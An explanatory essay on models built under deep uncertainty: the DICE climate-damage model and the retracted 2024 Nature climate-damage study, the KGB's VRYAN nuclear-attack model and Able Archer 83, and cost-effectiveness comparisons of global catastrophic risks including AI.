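The share lost to warming comes from the damage function:

share of output lost = 0.003467 × (warming in °C)²

At 2 degrees of warming, the loss is 0.003467 × 4, or 1.4% of output. At 6 degrees it is 0.003467 × 36, or 12.5%. Tripling the warming multiplies the damage by nine, but the loss at 6 degrees is still surprisingly mild. Barrage and Nordhaus expect the world economy to be about six and a half times as large in 2100 as it was in 2015. With 12.5% damage, it would still be about six times its 2015 size.

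Anyone can work out those two percentages on paper, but judging how much to cut emissions and when is much harder, because each cut costs money now, reduces damage for centuries and changes how much people can invest. The cost also rises steeply as the cuts get deeper. By the model's formula, halving emissions in 2020 would have cost 1.8% of output and eliminating them 10.9%. The program searches for the path of cuts that gives the highest total welfare over all generations, and can run 11 scenarios covering 500 years in 12 seconds.

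The loop also includes losses that a person could easily miss. *Investment incentive reduced by climate damages can be restored by optimal policy* simulated unchecked warming and found that direct damage accounted for only 60% of the income lost by 2100. Another 21% came from people having less income to invest, and 19% from people investing less because they expected lower returns.

The next table compares four policies in DICE-2023. The last column gives the gain in the value of all present and future consumption, compared with continuing current policies.

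| Policy | Warming in 2100 | Output lost to damage in 2100 | Gain, trillions of dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current policies | 3.8°C | 5.0% | 0 |
| Paris Agreement pledges, extended | 3.3°C | 3.7% | 76 |
| Warming limited to 2°C | 2.0°C | 1.4% | 83 |
| Highest total welfare | 2.7°C | 2.6% | 107 |

The 2°C limit reduces damage the most, but it ranks second because the last part of that reduction costs more than Barrage and Nordhaus think it is worth. All the gains are calculated on the assumption that every country takes part and cuts emissions in the cheapest way, which the two economists call extremely optimistic.

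### What a future dollar is worth

The model also needs a discount rate, the yearly percentage by which people mark down future costs and benefits. If warming will do $1 trillion of damage in 100 years, preventing it is worth $1 trillion/(1 + r)¹⁰⁰ today, where r is the discount rate. This is about $226 billion at 1.5% and $12 billion at 4.5%. A programme that costs $100 billion now and is certain to prevent the damage would be worth funding at 1.5% but not at 4.5%, even though the damage is the same in both cases.

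In DICE the rate has two parts:

discount rate ≈ ρ + φ × growth in consumption per person

The first part, ρ, discounts the welfare of later generations simply because they live later. Barrage and Nordhaus set it at 1% a year. The second part accounts for future people being richer, which makes an extra dollar worth less to them. With φ at 1.5, an extra dollar is worth about 35% as much to someone with twice the consumption. If consumption grows by 2% a year, the discount rate is 1% + 1.5 × 2%, or 4%. The average in DICE-2023 is 3.9% between 2020 and 2100.

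Barrage and Nordhaus also ran the model at fixed rates. The third column shows the social cost of carbon, which is the value today of all the damage from one more tonne of carbon dioxide.

| Discount rate | Value today of $1 trillion in 100 years | Social cost of carbon, 2020 | Warming in 2100 under the best policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $8 billion | $33 | 3.0°C |
| 4% | $20 billion | $51 | 2.9°C |
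| 3% | $52 billion | $87 | 2.6°C |
| 2% | $138 billion | $170 | 2.2°C |
| 1% | $370 billion | $429 | 1.9°C |

A government that moves from 5% to 1% should therefore be willing to pay 13 times as much to avoid a tonne of emissions.

Barrage and Nordhaus chose ρ and φ to match market returns on investment. The argument for this is that money not spent on the climate could earn those returns and leave future people richer. But the argument holds only if somebody sets the money aside for them. Market rates also reflect how people now alive weigh their own present against their own future, and it is not obvious that the same rate should apply to people who will be born in 2100.

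### Damage at temperatures nobody has measured

Robert Pindyck, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argued in 2013 that damage functions have almost no basis in theory or data, especially at high temperatures, and that models built on them give a false impression of precision. The next table illustrates the problem by comparing three damage functions. The second column is the DICE function. The third is a more pessimistic function that Barrage and Nordhaus tested, based on a review by the economists Howard and Sterner. The fourth is an invented curve that adds a term in the seventh power of warming to the DICE function.

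| Warming | DICE-2023 | Howard and Sterner | Invented curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2°C | 1.4% | 4% | 1.4% |
| 3°C | 3.1% | 9% | 3.4% |
| 4°C | 5.5% | 16% | 7.7% |
| 6°C | 12.5% | 36% | 50% |

The DICE curve and the invented one are almost identical up to 3 degrees, so evidence from today's climate cannot distinguish between them. At 6 degrees, the loss from one curve is four times the loss from the other. Barrage and Nordhaus chose a squared term because reviews of the research supported it, but those reviews cover only modest warming. With the Howard and Sterner curve, the best policy keeps warming in 2100 just below 2 degrees, so the order of policies in the first table also depends on the choice of damage curve.

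Barrage and Nordhaus concede much of this. They call damage the "thorniest issue" in climate economics and put a "warning label" on their damage function outside the range of 1 to 4 degrees. Of the 3.12% loss at 3 degrees, 1.62 percentage points come from published studies of damage, 1 point from a study of tipping points (abrupt changes such as the collapse of an ice sheet), and half a point from their own judgement about everything left out. They reply that a simple model is useful for insight into particular questions, and that their scenarios stay within that range for the first 100 years.

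The second reply depends partly on the discount rate. With current policies, warming in DICE reaches 5.4 degrees by 2150. At a rate of 3.5% a year, a dollar of damage in 2150 is worth about one cent in 2020, so a large error in the damage estimate at that temperature would hardly change the results. At 1%, it is worth 27 cents. People who give future generations more weight therefore need to know much more about damage at high temperatures, where there is the least evidence.

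DICE has projected warming more accurately than economic output. Its 1992 version projected 1.17 degrees of warming by 2015, compared with about 1.15 in the latest data. Its projection of world output in 2100 was about one-seventh of the current projection, partly because economists have since changed how they compare currencies. Barrage and Nordhaus call the history of output projections "a complete disaster". They can't check the damage projections in a similar way because nobody can measure the damage directly.

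Estimates of damage still differ widely, even for warming that has already happened. *Climate change and monetary policy* (Lane, 2026), a speech by a member of the European Central Bank's executive board, cites an analysis which found that world income per person would be more than 20% higher without the warming between 1960 and 2019. The DICE function gives a loss of about 0.5% at the temperature of 2020. Much of the gap probably comes from disagreement over whether warming lowers output only in the year it occurs or also slows growth for years afterwards.

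Many climate scientists think the models are too optimistic. Common Dreams' *Scientists Warn 'Garbage' Models Underestimate Risk of Economic Collapse From Climate Crisis* (2026) describes a survey of 68 climate scientists by the University of Exeter and the think tank Carbon Tracker. Its lead author, Jesse Abrams, said that economic models systematically underestimate damage because they leave out cascading failures and thresholds. These scientists are well placed to judge which physical effects are missing, but their opinions are weaker evidence of how much income those effects would destroy, because that is an economic question.

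### Rare outcomes that dominate the average

In 2009 the Harvard economist Martin Weitzman raised a different problem, which would remain even if the damage function were right on average. He argued that a small chance of ruin could outweigh everything else in the calculation. The welfare formula in DICE is enough to show how. With φ at 1.5, and taking present consumption as 1, the loss of welfare when a share c of consumption remains is

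2 × (1/√c − 1)

| Consumption lost | Loss of welfare |
|---|---|
| 3% | 0.03 |
| 60% | 1.2 |
| 99% | 18 |
| 99.99% | 198 |

A 1-in-500 chance of losing 99% of consumption is an expected loss of 0.2% of consumption, far less than a certain loss of 3%. But its expected welfare loss is slightly greater, at about 0.036 against 0.031. Between the last two rows, remaining consumption falls a hundredfold and the harm grows about tenfold. If each further hundredfold fall is more than a tenth as likely as the one before, the expected welfare loss grows without limit. Weitzman thought the probabilities might well fall this slowly, because people have so little evidence about extreme warming.

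Nordhaus replied in 2011 that the result holds only if probabilities fall slowly enough and the loss of welfare has no limit as consumption approaches zero. If either condition fails, the total is finite. This answers the claim that the loss is infinite, but Weitzman's practical point still holds, because a finite total can depend mostly on very unlikely and poorly understood outcomes. An analyst who runs DICE once, with a best guess for every parameter, will miss those outcomes. A Monte Carlo simulation can include them, but someone has to choose how likely they are.

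### The 2024 study in *Nature*

In April 2024, *Nature* published *The economic commitment of climate change*, by Maximilian Kotz, Anders Levermann and Leonie Wenz of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research (PIK) in Germany. They tried to estimate damage directly from economic records, using output figures for states, provinces and similar regions, about 20 per country on average. They fitted an equation that linked each region's yearly economic growth to changes in average temperature, temperature variability, total rainfall, the number of wet days and extreme daily rain. They let the effect of each change depend on other conditions, such as how warm the region already was.

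They also allowed the effects to continue for up to ten years. If a degree of warming cuts growth by half a percentage point in one year only, output ends up about 0.5% lower, but if it also does so in each of the following nine years, output ends up about 5% lower.

Kotz and his colleagues estimated that average income in 2049 would be 19% lower than without further climate change, with a likely range of 11% to 29%. They put the yearly cost at $38 trillion, six times the cost of limiting warming to 2 degrees, and estimated that the loss could reach 62% by 2100. DICE gives a loss of only about 1.6% in 2050, even though its figure includes the effects of past warming.

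The study quickly affected policy. The Network for Greening the Financial System, a group of central banks and financial supervisors, publishes climate scenarios that banks use to test their own exposure. It adopted the study's damage function in November 2024 (NGFS, 2024). Projected losses in 2050 rose from 2–5% of world output to 7–15%, mainly because of the lasting effects. The gap between the best and worst scenarios grew from 3 percentage points to 8, which made the case for cutting emissions look much stronger. The network warned that the estimates were highly uncertain and left out tipping points, migration and long-term adaptation. A month later, the US Congressional Budget Office also cited the study, according to Daily Caller News Foundation's *Turns Out Major Climate Study Peddled By Media Relied On Bunk Data* (2025).

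### One country's data

Thomas Bearpark, Dylan Hogan and Solomon Hsiang, of Stanford University, noticed that the projected loss for 2100 was about three times as large as similar earlier estimates. They used a simple form of sensitivity analysis, rerunning the analysis with a different country left out each time. Removing Uzbekistan reduced the projected loss from 62% to 23% for 2100 and from 19% to 6% for 2050, according to The Daily Climate's *Data glitch in Uzbek GDP skews major climate damage forecast*.

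The three economists then looked at the Uzbek figures, in which output appeared to fall by nearly 90% in 2000 and, in some regions, to rise by more than 90% in 2010. Fergana's *Nature: Errors in Data on Uzbekistan Skewed Global Climate Damage Forecasts* notes that in World Bank data the country's yearly growth stayed between −0.2% and 7.7%. PIK's *Questions and answers about Nature study on economic damages* (2025) traces the fall in 2000 to figures for 1995–1999 converted at market exchange rates instead of rates that allow for local prices. The figures from 2000 onwards came from a different source.

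One small country can matter this much in a worldwide dataset because programs that fit such equations usually minimise the sum of squared errors. A fall of 90% is a change of −2.3 in natural logarithms. If an ordinary year's growth is off by 0.03, the false collapse adds as much to that sum as (2.3/0.03)², or nearly 6,000, ordinary errors. The fitted equation will therefore tend to link the collapse to any change in the weather that matches it, and when effects can last ten years, many years of weather could supply a match.

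### Twenty regions that move together

Christof Schötz, of the Technical University of Munich and PIK itself, found a separate fault (Schötz 2025, in *Matters Arising*). Kotz and his colleagues had calculated their uncertainty as if the regions were independent, but the parts of regional growth that the equation did not explain had an average correlation of 0.65 between regions of the same country.

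For a simple average, n regions with correlation ρ contain as much information as n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. With 20 regions and a correlation of 0.65, that is about 1.5 independent regions. Splitting a country into 20 parts would then add very little information, and the true margin of error would be more than three times as wide as the reported one. The exact figure for the study's equation differs, but engineers face the same problem when a shared cause disables several pumps.

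When Schötz allowed for these correlations, the results for high and low emissions were no longer statistically distinguishable before 2100, whereas in the original study they had separated in 2049. This means that these data cannot show how much harm warming does, not that warming is harmless. In *Too Big to Fail*, the critic Roger Pielke (2025) makes a similar point about the other critique. He writes that once the Uzbek data are corrected, the damage is not statistically different from zero at any point in the century.

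### The revision and the retraction

Kotz and his colleagues accepted most of the criticism and posted a new analysis in August 2025. They corrected the Uzbek data, removed growth rates that spanned two data sources, added a control for long-term economic trends and allowed for correlation between regions within 500 kilometres of each other. PIK's *Nature study on economic damages from climate change revised* (2025) gives the new estimates, and PIK's answers to questions about the study give their ranges.

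| Estimate for mid-century | Original | Revised |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of income | 19% | 17% |
| Likely range | 11–29% | 6–31% |
| Yearly damage | $38 trillion | $32 trillion |
| Damage compared with the cost of limiting warming to 2°C | 6 times | 5 times |

The change looks small compared with the fall from 19% to 6% that the critics found, partly because they removed Uzbekistan and kept the original method, while the new analysis corrected Uzbekistan's data and also changed the method. According to the new analysis, its estimate stays inside the main range when Uzbekistan is removed. But that range, 6% to 31%, is so wide that the estimate could change a lot and still fall inside it.

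Schötz told Retraction Watch (2025) that the revision had not resolved his objection, because regions in the same economy move together even when they are far apart. The authors replied that the correlations weakened with distance. Schötz's own figures support his objection. Regions of the same country more than 1,000 kilometres apart had a correlation of 0.66, compared with 0.17 for regions of different countries less than 1,000 kilometres apart. Correlations may still weaken with distance on average, since distant regions are usually in different countries, but a limit of 500 kilometres misses the strong correlations between distant regions of countries such as China and the United States.

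*Nature* judged the changes too large for a correction, and the authors retracted the study on 3 December 2025. PIK's *Authors retract Nature study on economic damages from climate change* (2025) says they took full responsibility and planned to submit a new version for peer review.

### The checks that missed the error

Several checks missed the problem before the critics found it. The authors' own tests did not catch it, and neither did the journal's reviewers. *Nature* corrected the article in July 2024 for figures printed in the wrong units, but no one noticed the problem with the Uzbek data. The central banks' network adopted the damage function four months later. The network openly warned that the estimates covered a wide range, but that warning gave users no reason to suspect a faulty input.

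Hopper of the Bank Policy Institute may have given an earlier warning. A post published by AEI, an American think tank, quotes him as saying that he sent a critique to the lead author and to *Nature*'s editors. The institute represents large banks, which have an interest in milder scenarios, but that is no reason to ignore a technical criticism.

Critics found the problems with established checks that took few resources. The Stanford economists removed countries one at a time and compared the strange figures with another source. Schötz used the paper's public data and code to test whether the errors were independent. The estimate was unusually high, which gave critics a reason to look. They might well have missed an equally serious mistake that produced an ordinary estimate.

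After the critiques appeared, the network posted a notice on its page for NGFS (2024) saying that the revision of the study had "limited impacts on results". NGFS (2025), published after the retraction, is more cautious. It tells users to take the retraction into account and promises a new method in the scenarios due at the end of 2026, with advice from a new independent scientific committee. Until then, banks can still use most of the 2024 figures for the cost of moving away from fossil fuels, because these do not depend on the retracted study.

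## The KGB's computer model of the risk of nuclear attack

In the 1980s the KGB, the Soviet Union's security and intelligence service, used a computer model to judge when the United States might be tempted to strike first with nuclear weapons. Economists can measure how much the planet has warmed, but there is almost nothing to measure when estimating the chance of a surprise nuclear attack, because no country has ever used nuclear weapons against another that also had them.

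Most of what outsiders know about the model comes from *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), a once top-secret report by the US President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board. The board read hundreds of documents and held more than 75 interviews, but its account of the program is second-hand, and it never saw the model's individual inputs. Censors removed most of the report's sources before releasing it in 2015.

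### A score for Soviet strength

The KGB developed the model in the mid-1970s and began running it in 1979. It was called VRYAN, from the Russian for "surprise nuclear missile attack". According to the Board, the KGB had told the Politburo, the Soviet Union's ruling committee, that it could no longer assess the Soviet-American balance without a computer. Western technology was advancing quickly and relations with the United States had become more complicated.

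Military and economic specialists built the program around 40,000 weighted elements. They reportedly based these on the military, political and economic factors they believed had decided the Second World War. About 200 KGB employees entered new data, and the state planning agency supplied secret figures on the budget, the labour force, natural resources and currency reserves.

The program gave the combined power of the United States a fixed value of 100 and scored the Soviet Union against it.

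| Soviet score | What it meant |
|---|---|
| 70 | A desirable margin of safety |
| 60 | Safe against an American first strike |
| 45 | The actual score by 1984 |
| 40 | The critical level, below which the country was dangerously inferior |

Some KGB officers at first hoped that technical progress would raise the score, but it fell. The Board gives only one actual score, 45, so readers can't tell from its report how fast the score fell.

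If the score dropped below 40, the KGB and the military would tell the political leaders that they could not guarantee the country's security. The report also includes a claim, its source blacked out, that the Soviet Union would then attack first within a few weeks. That claim needs caution because the Board found no evidence that the Politburo had made plans based on the score, and the model apparently had no link to military plans. The Politburo received results every month, but it is unclear how much influence they had. Almost all the top leaders had trained as engineers, and the Board suspected that a number from a computer appealed to them. Researchers have since studied this appeal in experiments.

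There is little other evidence about the model. *Forecasting Nuclear War*, by Schaefer, Jones and Fischer, quotes Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who secretly worked for Britain. He described a large computer model that weighted military, economic and psychological factors, but he said it was in the Defence Ministry. There may have been two models, or one of the accounts may be wrong. Markus Wolf, East Germany's spy chief, doubted that the Soviets would get their planned computer programs working.

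### How the weights decide the warning

A weighted index multiplies each score by its weight and adds the results, so the choice of weights can determine whether it gives a warning. In the following invented example, two analysts agree on every fact but choose different weights.

| Factor | Soviet strength (US = 100) | First analyst's weight | Second analyst's weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armed forces | 90 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
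| Economy | 40 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Technology | 20 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| **Score** | | **66** | **38** |

The first analyst gets 54 + 8 + 4 = 66, which is safe on VRYAN's scale. The second gets 18 + 8 + 12 = 38, which is below the critical level. They disagree about how much each factor would matter to American leaders considering an attack, so better data on tanks or steel would not settle the disagreement.

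Using 40,000 elements instead of three does not remove this problem. The same specialists chose the elements with the same war in mind, so the errors in the weights may well not have cancelled out. An analyst would normally need at least 40,000 outcomes to estimate that many weights from data alone, and there had been no surprise nuclear attacks.

A simple sum also leaves out interactions. In the early 1980s about 95% of the Soviet missiles in silos could launch within minutes, but only if the leaders released special codes. The Board thought that the leaders would have no more than ten minutes to respond to a confirmed attack. The value of the missiles therefore depended on the warning system and on the health of a few elderly men, at a time when three Soviet leaders died in under three years. It is not known whether VRYAN allowed for this.

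The low score had some basis as a measure of military weakness. American analysts ran simulations meant to approximate VRYAN and found that, after a surprise American attack, Soviet forces could have delivered only about a quarter of the 6,100 warheads they needed for their wartime objectives. But the simulations estimated how badly an attack would have hurt the Soviet Union, not how likely the United States was to launch one.

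### A premise that no outcome could correct

The KGB's analysts assumed that the United States might attack if it ever gained decisive superiority. This assumption did not come from the data, but it led them to treat the program's measure of Soviet weakness as a measure of danger. Even a perfect measurement of relative strength would not have shown whether the assumption was true.

There was some evidence against it. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949 and did not attack the Soviet Union. A KGB analyst could fairly have replied that the American arsenal was small then, but no score could settle that argument about American intentions.

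The KGB could not have used later events to correct the model either. The absence of an attack fitted the premise whether the score stayed at 45, above the critical level, or fell to 38, below it, because the premise was only that the Americans *might* attack when the score was below that level. An attack while the score was high would have shown that something was wrong with the model, but too late to fix it.

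The model could also have made war more likely. In 1988 American intelligence analysts thought its results might have added to the urgency at KGB headquarters. Soviet military doctrine held that the side that launched a massive nuclear strike first had an overwhelming advantage. A falling score could therefore have pushed Soviet leaders towards striking first, even if the Americans had no plan to attack.

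### American models of war

American officials had related problems with their own models. *Models, Data, And War* (1980), a report by Congress's auditor, the GAO, examined how the Defense Department used computer models to decide what conventional forces it needed. The department was spending about a quarter of a billion dollars a year on quantitative studies.

The auditors began with a problem that a formula can solve. If a gun fires at an angle of 45 degrees, the range of the shell in feet is roughly the square of its speed in feet per second, divided by 32.2. A speed of 412.3 gives a range of one mile, and anyone can check this by firing the gun. The auditors called the question of which forces NATO needs to defend Europe a "squishy" problem, meaning one without a well-defined mathematical form. Analysts with the same knowledge can build plausible models of it that lead to very different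 conclusions, and nobody can prove any of them right or wrong.

One model of a war in Europe used "breakpoints", the casualty percentages at which each side would give up a battle. Suppose an attacker loses 2% of its original force a day and withdraws at 20%, while the defender loses 3% a day. The attacker withdraws after ten days, so the defender wins if its breakpoint is 31% but loses if it is 29%, which it reaches just before the attacker withdraws. GAO warned that a small change to a single breakpoint could drastically change the whole model's policy implications. It also cited research showing that the breakpoint assumption conflicted with records of how real battles had ended.

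The modellers had left out the weather because they thought it would affect both sides alike. But bad weather that slowed an attack could help the defender by giving it time to bring in more troops.

GAO wanted officials to keep using the models to extend their own judgement, and to publish the assumptions along with the results. The department replied that its existing rules were satisfactory. Its modellers could at least have compared their breakpoints with past battles, whereas the KGB could not make such a comparison for a nuclear attack.

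### Officers who reported what Moscow wanted

The KGB also searched for direct signs of an attack, an effort that became known as Operation RYaN. Yuri Andropov, who headed the agency at the time and became the country's leader in November 1982, launched the search in two speeches in 1981. He told officers that they must not miss preparations for a nuclear strike (National Security Archive, 2018). The Board uses the name VRYAN for both the search and the computer model, but they worked differently.

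By the mid-1980s the KGB had a list of 292 possible signs of a coming nuclear attack. They included activity in the White House car park. Some, such as the mass slaughter of cattle, reflected how the Soviet side would have prepared for war. Fischer, a retired CIA officer, writes in *Forecasting Nuclear War* that the KGB and its East German partners apparently did not rank or weight the signs. He could not find out how many signs would have meant that an attack was coming. If each sign had a 5% chance of appearing for harmless reasons in an ordinary month, officers would see about 15 of them a month on average.

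In February 1983 Moscow ordered its stations in NATO countries to report every two weeks, even if they had nothing new. None of the political officers working on this in London believed an attack was close, but they sent what they could find. One report described a local campaign for blood donors, because Moscow had asked about blood drives. Headquarters praised it as especially interesting. Another report, about a cruise missile exercise, came from a British newspaper but reached Moscow as a top-priority cable. The Board describes a cycle in which worried leaders demanded more reports, which worried them further. A hundred such reports would be much weaker evidence than they looked, because the same request had produced them all.

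This account is convincing for London, but it relies heavily on Gordievsky. Schaefer and colleagues confirm much of what he said about Moscow's orders, but no RYaN summary from November 1983 is available to show what headquarters made of the replies. The surviving summaries, from 1986 to 1989, include measured descriptions of NATO exercises. Vadim Bakatin, the last head of the KGB, said the work amounted to regular reports that no country planned to drop nuclear bombs in the next few days. Demand from Moscow probably distorted some reports, but it is hard to say how alarming they were overall.

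### Able Archer 83

From 7 to 11 November 1983, NATO held Able Archer, its yearly rehearsal of the procedures for releasing nuclear weapons. That year's exercise tested new procedures, and its scenario took NATO forces from normal readiness through several stages of alert. Moscow had warned in its February order that a real attack might begin under the guise of an exercise.

The Soviet reaction was larger than for any earlier Able Archer. Air force units in East Germany and Poland went on alert, and helicopters carried nuclear weapons from storage to the units that would use them. The Soviets also stopped all flights except intelligence missions from 4 to 10 November, probably to keep as many aircraft as possible ready for combat.

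Leonard Perroots was then the senior intelligence officer for the US Air Force in Europe. When the Americans detected that some Soviet air units had raised their alert, he recommended that US forces not raise theirs. The Board called this decision "fortuitous, if ill-informed". Perroots had received no guidance about Soviet fears, and the Americans learned the full extent of the alert only two weeks after the exercise. If US forces had also gone on alert during the nuclear exercise, Soviet officers would have seen one of the signs they were looking for.

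The outcome does not show that instinct is a good substitute for analysis, because an officer with the same instinct would also have held back if the Soviets had been about to attack. Perroots was uneasy about how the intelligence agencies had treated the episode, and he wrote to the head of the CIA and to the Board about it before he retired in 1989.

### Whether Soviet leaders expected an attack

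In May and August 1984, American analysts wrote that they strongly believed Soviet leaders saw no genuine danger of imminent conflict. Soviet forces as a whole had not gone on alert, and the leaders had good reasons to exaggerate the danger. Talk of war might turn Western Europeans against new American missiles or hurt President Reagan's chances of re-election.

The Board thought these judgements were far too confident. The analysts had admitted that they knew little about how Soviet leaders thought or made decisions. During Able Archer, analysts had also assumed that units they knew nothing about were not on alert. In June 1984 William Casey, the head of the CIA, had sent Reagan a list of signs that suggested the opposite, and had noted that some of the Soviet measures were costly. For example, the army had stopped lending trucks for the harvest, and the cost of doing so made it less likely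 that the measure was only propaganda.

The analysts did not reach agreement. An estimate in February 1988 accepted the evidence about VRYAN, but another that December repeated the old doubts.

Documents released since then partly support both sides. In 1981 Andropov told East Germany's security minister that the United States was preparing for war but was not willing to start one, though he added, "Maybe I am wrong." In May 1983 the foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, told the Politburo that he did not think the Americans would dare to use nuclear missiles without enough reason. Fischer concludes that the leaders were nervous, but not as frightened as some accounts suggest. The National Security Archive found that fear of a first strike reached the Politburo and the military's general staff, but found no evidence that the Soviets were about to launch nuclear weapons during Able Archer.

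Some leaders probably thought an attack possible enough to prepare for, though that does not mean they expected one. The Board admitted that the depth of their concern was hard to judge. It believed that the fear faded from late 1984, probably mainly because no attack had come. People could learn from the absence of an attack, but it could not be used to correct the model's weights. The search for signs of an attack continued even as the fear faded. The KGB had created a new division for it in July 1984, and the monthly reports continued until at least April 1989.

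### The Board's remedy

The Board objected more to the analysts' method of choosing one explanation and defending it than to their conclusion. For questions of grave importance, it wanted them to describe each main interpretation and give it two weights: a rough probability, such as "two to one", and the harm that would follow if officials wrongly rejected it. The Board suggested three interpretations of Soviet behaviour. The figures in the next table are invented, and the harm is in arbitrary units.

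| Interpretation | Probability | Harm if wrongly rejected | Probability × harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Propaganda to slow the American military build-up | 60% | 1 | 0.6 |
| Exaggeration to serve a power struggle or excuse a weak economy | 25% | 1 | 0.25 |
| Real fear of an American first strike | 15% | 100 | 15 |

The last interpretation is the least likely but deserves the most attention. Explanations can be ranked by expected loss, as hazards are, by multiplying the probability of each by the harm of wrongly rejecting it. The estimates of harm can be rough. With these probabilities, real fear outranks propaganda as long as wrongly rejecting it would do more than four times as much harm as wrongly rejecting propaganda.

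The analysts conceded deep in their May 1984 estimate that the Soviet fear might be genuine, but they should also have told readers what harm could follow if the estimate was wrong. Readers who understood that danger might have asked for less provocative exercises, and little would have been lost even if the fear turned out to be propaganda.

An obvious weakness of the method is that anyone can push an interpretation to the top by attaching an enormous harm to it. It also works best when the precaution is cheap and safe. The Soviets were in a harder position, because ignoring a real American attack and striking first by mistake could be equally fatal. But if the KGB's analysts had written out the alternatives, they would have had to compare VRYAN's premise with the possibility that the Americans were arming without intending to attack, which Andropov himself had suggested in 1981.

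## Comparing whole catastrophes with one another

The KGB's program dealt with a single danger. A government or charity that wants to prevent a global disaster also has to decide how to divide its spending among the risks of nuclear war, pandemics, asteroids and dangerous AI. Researchers call these global catastrophic risks, meaning risks of serious harm to human civilisation as a whole. Modern civilisation has never collapsed, so nobody can check a ranking of these risks against experience.

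### One assessment for every catastrophe

Baum and Barrett (2018), in *Towards an Integrated Assessment of Global Catastrophic Risk*, argue for a single study that covers all of these risks. It would ask what the risks are, how big they are, which actions would reduce them and by how much. The two researchers compare actions with this measure:

cost-effectiveness = (chance of catastrophe without the action − chance with it) × severity / cost

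Suppose the chance of a global catastrophe this century is 10%. One programme costs $50 million and lowers the chance to 9.9%. Another costs $10 million and lowers it to 9.95%. The second achieves half as much for a fifth of the money, so it is two and a half times as cost-effective. This comparison doesn't require an estimate of the catastrophe's severity, which is the same for both programmes and cancels out.

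Severity cancels out of the comparison only if all catastrophes are equally severe, which Baum and Barrett admit is a simplification. Civilisation might recover from one disaster in a century and never recover from another. Baum and Barrett describe the aftermath as the largest area of uncertainty in the field. Asteroids are perhaps the best-understood case. According to one analysis they cite, most of the risk of an impact of 200 megatons or more comes from asteroids between 300 metres and a kilometre across. But it is unclear how many people such an impact would kill.

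One reason to study the risks together is that a single measure can reduce several of them. A nuclear war, an asteroid impact and a volcanic eruption could all darken the sky and ruin harvests, and many other disasters would interrupt the supply of food and spare parts. Suppose three catastrophes have expected losses of 3, 2 and 1, in arbitrary units. A food reserve would avert 10% of each loss, or 0.6 in total, while a treaty would avert 15% of only the first loss, or 0.45. An analyst who studies only the largest risk will credit the reserve with 0.3 and choose the treaty. Baum and Barrett add that the relative size of two risks matters less when the same action reduces both, so the case for such measures depends less on estimates that nobody can make well.

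Other measures reduce one risk and raise another. *The Challenge of Analyzing Global Catastrophic Risks* (Baum, 2019) gives the example of nuclear power, which can slow global warming by replacing fossil fuels but can also help more countries build nuclear weapons. Restricting advanced AI might prevent a disaster caused by AI, but it might also deprive people of help in preventing other disasters.

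Nuclear disarmament is a third case, since nuclear weapons may make major wars rarer as well as deadlier. In an invented example, a world without them has a major war once in 50 years on average, and each war kills 50 million people, for an expected loss of 1 million lives a year. A world with them has such a war once in 500 years on average, and each kills a billion people, for an expected loss of 2 million lives a year. Deterrence makes war ten times rarer in this example, but each war is 20 times deadlier, so war would have to be 20 times rarer for the expected losses to be equal. An analyst has to estimate the size of the risks here, which she did not have to do for the food reserve.

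Baum's group has tried to improve the estimates for nuclear war by collecting 60 incidents that might have led to one, from a crisis over Iran in 1946 to a false missile alert in Hawaii in 2018. The collection resembles analysts' list of near misses at American reactors, but it is harder to use because historians disagree about how close each crisis came to war. For a reactor, engineers can work out which pumps would still have had to fail before a meltdown.

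### Foods that need no sunlight

*Long term cost-effectiveness of resilient foods for global catastrophes* (Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues, 2022) is probably the most direct attempt to rank spending on two catastrophes. It compares research on preventing a disaster caused by artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that could do every task at least as well as people, with research on foods that people could produce with little sunlight, such as mushrooms, seaweed and protein from bacteria that feed on natural gas. The case for the foods is that smoke from a nuclear war could block the sun for five years or more, while the world stores about half a year's worth of food. By one estimate cited in the paper, about 90% of the people who survived the war itself would then starve.

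The model has one half for each kind of spending, and both halves measure harm as a share of humanity's long-term potential. A Monte Carlo simulation compares the benefit per dollar of the two kinds of spending, as in the example with risks A and B.

The four researchers built two versions with the same structure. David Denkenberger chose the inputs for the first, taking several from a survey of researchers, and Anders Sandberg chose those for the second. The table shows the averages for the food half.

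| Input | Survey version | Expert version |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance of full-scale nuclear war | 0.6% | 0.5% |
| Long-term potential lost in such a war | 42% | 7% |
| Share of that loss prevented by preparing | 30% | 20% |
| Yearly chance of losing 10% of the world's food output | 3% | 0.9% |
| Long-term potential lost through such a shortfall | 13% | 0.03% |
| Share of that loss prevented by preparing | 30% | 30% |
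| Years for which the preparation stays useful | 20 | 75 |
| Cost | $80 million | $40 million |

Multiplying the first three figures in the survey version gives 0.6% × 42% × 30%, or about 0.08% of humanity's potential for each year of being prepared for nuclear war. The next three give about 0.12% for the smaller food shortages. The total of 0.2% matches the paper's average. The same calculation for the expert version gives less than 0.01%, almost all of it from nuclear war. The expert version partly offsets this difference by assuming that the preparation costs half as much and lasts nearly four times as long.

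The two versions give almost the same chance of nuclear war, for which there is some evidence. The survey version started from a fault tree of how the United States and Russia might go to war by mistake, which implied an average chance of about 2% a year. The modellers then allowed for 47 years without such a war, which cut the figure to just under 0.8%, and assumed that further peaceful years would lower it again. The two versions differ by a factor of more than 400 on how much a food shortage would harm the distant future, where no comparable record exists.

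For AI, the model starts with an average 16% chance of an existential catastrophe (one that destroys humanity or its potential) within 100 years and attributes 26% of that to AI, or about 4%. It combines this with a direct estimate of 8%, giving the 4% figure twice the weight. It then assumes that 500 researchers will be working on safety when the dangerous systems arrive, and that doubling their work would avert another 3% of the bad outcomes. One more researcher, whose whole career would cost $6 million, would then avert about 0.02% of the bad outcomes, allowing for the others that researcher draws into the field.

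Denkenberger and colleagues report how often the foods came out ahead, and by how much on average.

| Money for foods | Survey version: foods ahead | Ratio of averages | Expert version: foods ahead | Ratio of averages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The next dollar | 98% | 400 | 99% | 100 |
| Average over $100 million | 92% | 20 | 97% | 10 |
| The 100 millionth dollar | 84% | 6 | 93% | 4 |

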